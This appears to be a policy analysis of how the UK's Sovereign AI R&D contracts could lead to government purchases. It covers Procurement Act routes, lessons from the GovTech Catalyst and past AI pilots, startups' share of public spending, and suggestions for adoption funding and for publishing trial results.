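The exemption that very probably lets Sovereign AI limit the competition to British companies covers research, experimental development, and making and testing prototypes. Under the government's *Guidance: Exempted Contracts*, it does not cover commercial production. A department can't get around this by adding a £10 million order to a £2 million R&D contract. The whole contract loses the exemption if the order is its main purpose and the department could reasonably buy it separately.

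The Procurement Act lets a buyer combine research and purchase in a single competition, called a competitive flexible procedure, and design the stages itself. A department could pay five companies to build prototypes, test the best two on hospital wards, and give the winner a five-year supply contract. Clifford recommended multi-stage competitions of this kind in his 2025 plan, with startups paid at each round they got through.

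If the competition included the purchase, the UK's trade agreements would normally open it to foreign companies. Sovereign AI appears to have kept the competition British and left the purchase out, which postpones foreign competition until a department wants to buy.

### The legal routes to a purchase

By default, a new competition follows a successful demonstration. The company that ran the trial starts with an advantage because it has results and knows the users, but a rival with a cheaper or better product can still win. Officials also have to describe what they need without copying the first company's description of its product.

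The alternatives are a framework, which is a list of suppliers that have already competed for a place, and a direct award, in which the department chooses a supplier without a competition. The government's *Guidance: Direct Award* sets out when a department may do this.

| Route | When a department can use it | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New competition | At any time | A rival may win |
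| Framework | When the company is on the list and the list covers the product | The company may have to wait for the list to reopen |
| Direct award: prototype | For early development and testing | The department can't buy more than the tests require |
| Direct award: single supplier | When only one company has the necessary rights or technology | Any reasonable alternative rules this out |
| Direct award: compatible additions | When changing supplier would cause disproportionate technical difficulties | The company must already be a supplier |
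| Direct award: repeat purchase | Broadly, within five years of the original contract | The original competition must have followed the Act and announced the plan |
| Direct award: armed forces | When the forces need it to maintain or improve their capability | Large awards need Cabinet Office approval |

A repeat purchase would be the simplest route to a second contract for a successful demonstrator. *Using your procurement as an enabler for future direct awards*, a government discussion paper, covers planning a first contract with this in mind. An R&D contract that is exempt from the Act is easier to award, but it probably doesn't qualify for a repeat purchase because officials didn't award it under the Act's competitive procedures.

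The single-supplier route applies only when the buyer has no reasonable alternatives, so a startup may not qualify just because it keeps its IP. If a hospital needs good discharge predictions and three other companies can provide them, the hospital has reasonable alternatives, even though only the startup can sell its particular software.

Paying for more development is legally easier. Sanchez-Graells points out in *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* that the Act allows direct awards for prototypes even when the buyer isn't the only one to benefit. This helps when a product needs another six months of work. But combined with the preference for funding new projects, it could leave a company going from one pilot to the next without ever making an ordinary sale.

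Arondite has the most options for a follow-on contract. The Navy already uses its Cobalt software, so the MOD could argue that another supplier's planning tool would be hard to connect to it, or that the forces need Arondite's tool to maintain their capability. The national security exemption might also apply, although *PPN 025 Protecting the UK's national security through public procurement* requires officials to decide this case by case. If Arondite has to compete, it may be able to use a separate £180 million MOD framework for digital decision tools, which runs until January 2029 and reopens to new suppliers from time to time, according to the government's contracts website (Contracts Finder, 2026).

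A company that wins an NHS contract will have fewer shortcuts. Even if a hospital finds grounds for a direct award, it must normally publish a notice before awarding the contract and usually observe an eight-day standstill, so competitors can object.

### What happened to the GovTech Catalyst

In 2017, the government announced the GovTech Catalyst, a £20 million fund that worked much like Sovereign AI's scheme. Public bodies proposed problems, and companies competed for R&D services contracts, as *How GovTech Catalyst works* explains. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which ran the fund, received 93 problems and chose 15, according to GDS's *What the multi-disciplinary GovTech Catalyst team has learned one year on* (2019). An average of 40 suppliers bid for each one.

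For each problem, up to five suppliers shared as much as £250,000 to build prototypes in three months. Up to two of them could then share £1 million for a year of further work, according to the *GovTech Catalyst overview*.

All 75 supplier teams in the GovTech Catalyst produced a prototype. The Government Digital Service's *How the GovTech Catalyst is helping to grow the GovTech sector* (2020) presents this as better than expected, comparing it with 91% for startups in British accelerator programmes. But it mainly suggests that building a prototype was the easy part. In the programme's first year, GDS had already described how hard it was to connect new technology to old systems, move data safely and make the products work at a larger scale.

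Public bodies also underestimated the work on their side. All the money went to suppliers, so officials had to help them on top of their normal jobs. The Government Digital Service's *What we learnt from the first phase of the GovTech Catalyst* (2020) reports that the fund achieved most where the public body stopped treating it as a side project. Davies and colleagues recount that, at a discussion held for a parliamentary inquiry in 2019, startups blamed too little funding and cumbersome processes.

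Some good results for the government were disappointing for suppliers, because a startup can help a department understand its problem and still end up with no sale. A Home Office team learned enough from the prototypes to continue the work with its own staff, partly because the government could then keep the IP. The Northern Ireland Audit Office had a two-part challenge. A review recommended further development for one part but suggested checking whether a product already on sale would do for the other, according to the *GovTech Catalyst recommendations emailed to Steering Board*. Both decisions may have saved public money.

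Other companies did benefit. One supplier told GDS that the Catalyst was its first client and that it had since won several large contracts, creating 10 to 20 jobs.

In June 2020, GDS looked forward to adoption "across the whole of the public sector". It does not appear to have published how many products were widely adopted, so the fund's most important result is unknown.

### The record of government AI pilots

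The National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% were using AI, usually for only one or two purposes. About 70% were piloting or planning it. In its March 2025 report, the Public Accounts Committee found few examples of successful large-scale use. It also criticised the government for having no systematic way to collect what departments had learned from their pilots.

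Clifford's plan was meant to change this with an approach called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Officials would look for useful technology, test it quickly, and spread what worked. In a progress report a year later, the UK government said it had met 38 of the plan's 50 commitments. Those commitments can include publishing a strategy or setting up a team, so the figure doesn't show how many pilots grew.

Minute, a tool that writes up meetings, had reached 1,000 officials in 22 councils, or about 45 per council. England has more than 300 councils. AI that helps read chest X-rays had spread much further, and the NHS was using it on a third of all chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. A national fund had paid hospitals to install these tools, but the R&D scheme won't pay for installation.

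The government also started designing some projects for wider use. In November 2025, it published a tender for a tool to help councils decide planning applications, aiming to halve the time taken on the simplest ones. It planned regional trials by May 2026 and readiness for national use in 2027, so bidders could at least see what was supposed to happen after the trials.

The most recent review, the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (June 2026), covers a group of projects across several departments. It reported that departments could run good pilots but that expanding them was "slow and resource intensive". Teams struggled to prove the value of their projects early on, to buy what they needed and to get their data ready. Several departments were doing similar work without sharing it. The successes included AI that had summarised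 more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service. But the review gave no figure for how many projects had reached wide use, so there is still no success rate to judge the new scheme against.

GDS concluded that the government should support a smaller number of large projects. Less than three months later, Sovereign AI opened a scheme made up of many fairly small ones. The two decisions are compatible, because Sovereign AI also wants to help companies grow, and a startup can't run a national programme. But departments that have just promised to concentrate on a few big projects may have little time for dozens of new demonstrators.

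### How much the government buys from small companies

Small companies do well in competitions designed for them. More than 90% of the Catalyst's early funding went to SMEs, but SMEs won only 26% of central government's contracts in 2018–19, according to GDS. SMEs can include 30-year-old companies with 200 staff, and startups do worse than SMEs as a whole. Davies and colleagues cite an estimate that startups received less than 3% of government procurement spending between 2012 and 2014.

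These figures are old and measure different things, but they give an idea of how much harder the ordinary market is. A startup that won an R&D contract against other startups may next have to beat a supplier with a sales team, a place on the relevant frameworks and ten years of contracts with the same department.

Davies and colleagues also report that the ten largest technology suppliers' share of the government market fell from 53% to 39% after reforms that began in 2011, so the government can change its buying habits. It spends about £14 billion a year on digital technology. One more percentage point of that would earn startups an extra £140 million a year, compared with a maximum of £180 million over the life of Sovereign AI's scheme.

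### Will this scheme do better?

The new contracts are large and long enough for a proper test. The Catalyst's first-phase suppliers each received about £50,000 for three months. Most of Sovereign AI's contracts should be worth at least £1 million, and Doubleword has 18 months. Sovereign AI can also invest in a company, which could keep it in business while a department arranges a purchase.

A successful trial is more likely to lead to a purchase if the person who controls the budget takes part. If only an innovation team hosts it, the company may have to start again with a budget holder who knows nothing about the trial. Departments helped to set the problems, which should give them an interest in the solutions, but this matters less. The Catalyst's problems also came from public bodies, and that wasn't enough to ensure they bought the solutions.

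The strongest reason for doubt is that the government has announced no money for buying successful products. Sanchez-Graells similarly argued that the recommendations in Clifford's plan could not be carried out "without a dedicated and ambitious investment plan". Ministers have since raised the scheme's budget, but the increase pays for more R&D. They also haven't announced any money for the time that nurses, soldiers and officials will spend on the trials, so the scheme could repeat one of the Catalyst's mistakes.

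The government could set aside £30 million, a sixth of the maximum budget, to help departments adopt products that work. That would provide £1 million each for 30 products, covering installation, training and the first year's licences. Departments would still have to follow procurement law when buying them, and the competition would fund fewer demonstrators. But 30 products in regular use would benefit the public more than another dozen successful trials of products that no department adopts.

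Departments could also decide before a trial what result would persuade them to buy. For example, a hospital can promise to open a competition within three months if the software frees beds at least four hours earlier, and it can ask for the money in time for the next financial year. It can't promise the contract to the company running the trial, but the company would know what it had to achieve, and its investors would know that a sale was possible.

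### What the government will publish

The government has not publicly committed to reporting the results of the demonstrations or whether any department later buys the products. If the contracts are exempt from the Procurement Act, its normal rules on publishing contract notices don't apply.

Departments publish monthly lists of payments above £25,000, so anyone can check whether one of them is still paying Doubleword a year after the contract ends. The MOD may leave out sensitive payments, and a payment doesn't prove that staff use the product, but a company that no longer appears on the lists has probably not made a large sale.

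Failed trials are the least likely to become public, because neither the company nor the officials who chose it will want to advertise a failure. Yet other departments could save a lot of money by knowing what had already failed and why. Sovereign AI could publish a page on each project a year after it ends, giving the original target, the measured result, and whether any public body is still paying for the product. The MOD could withhold the military details.
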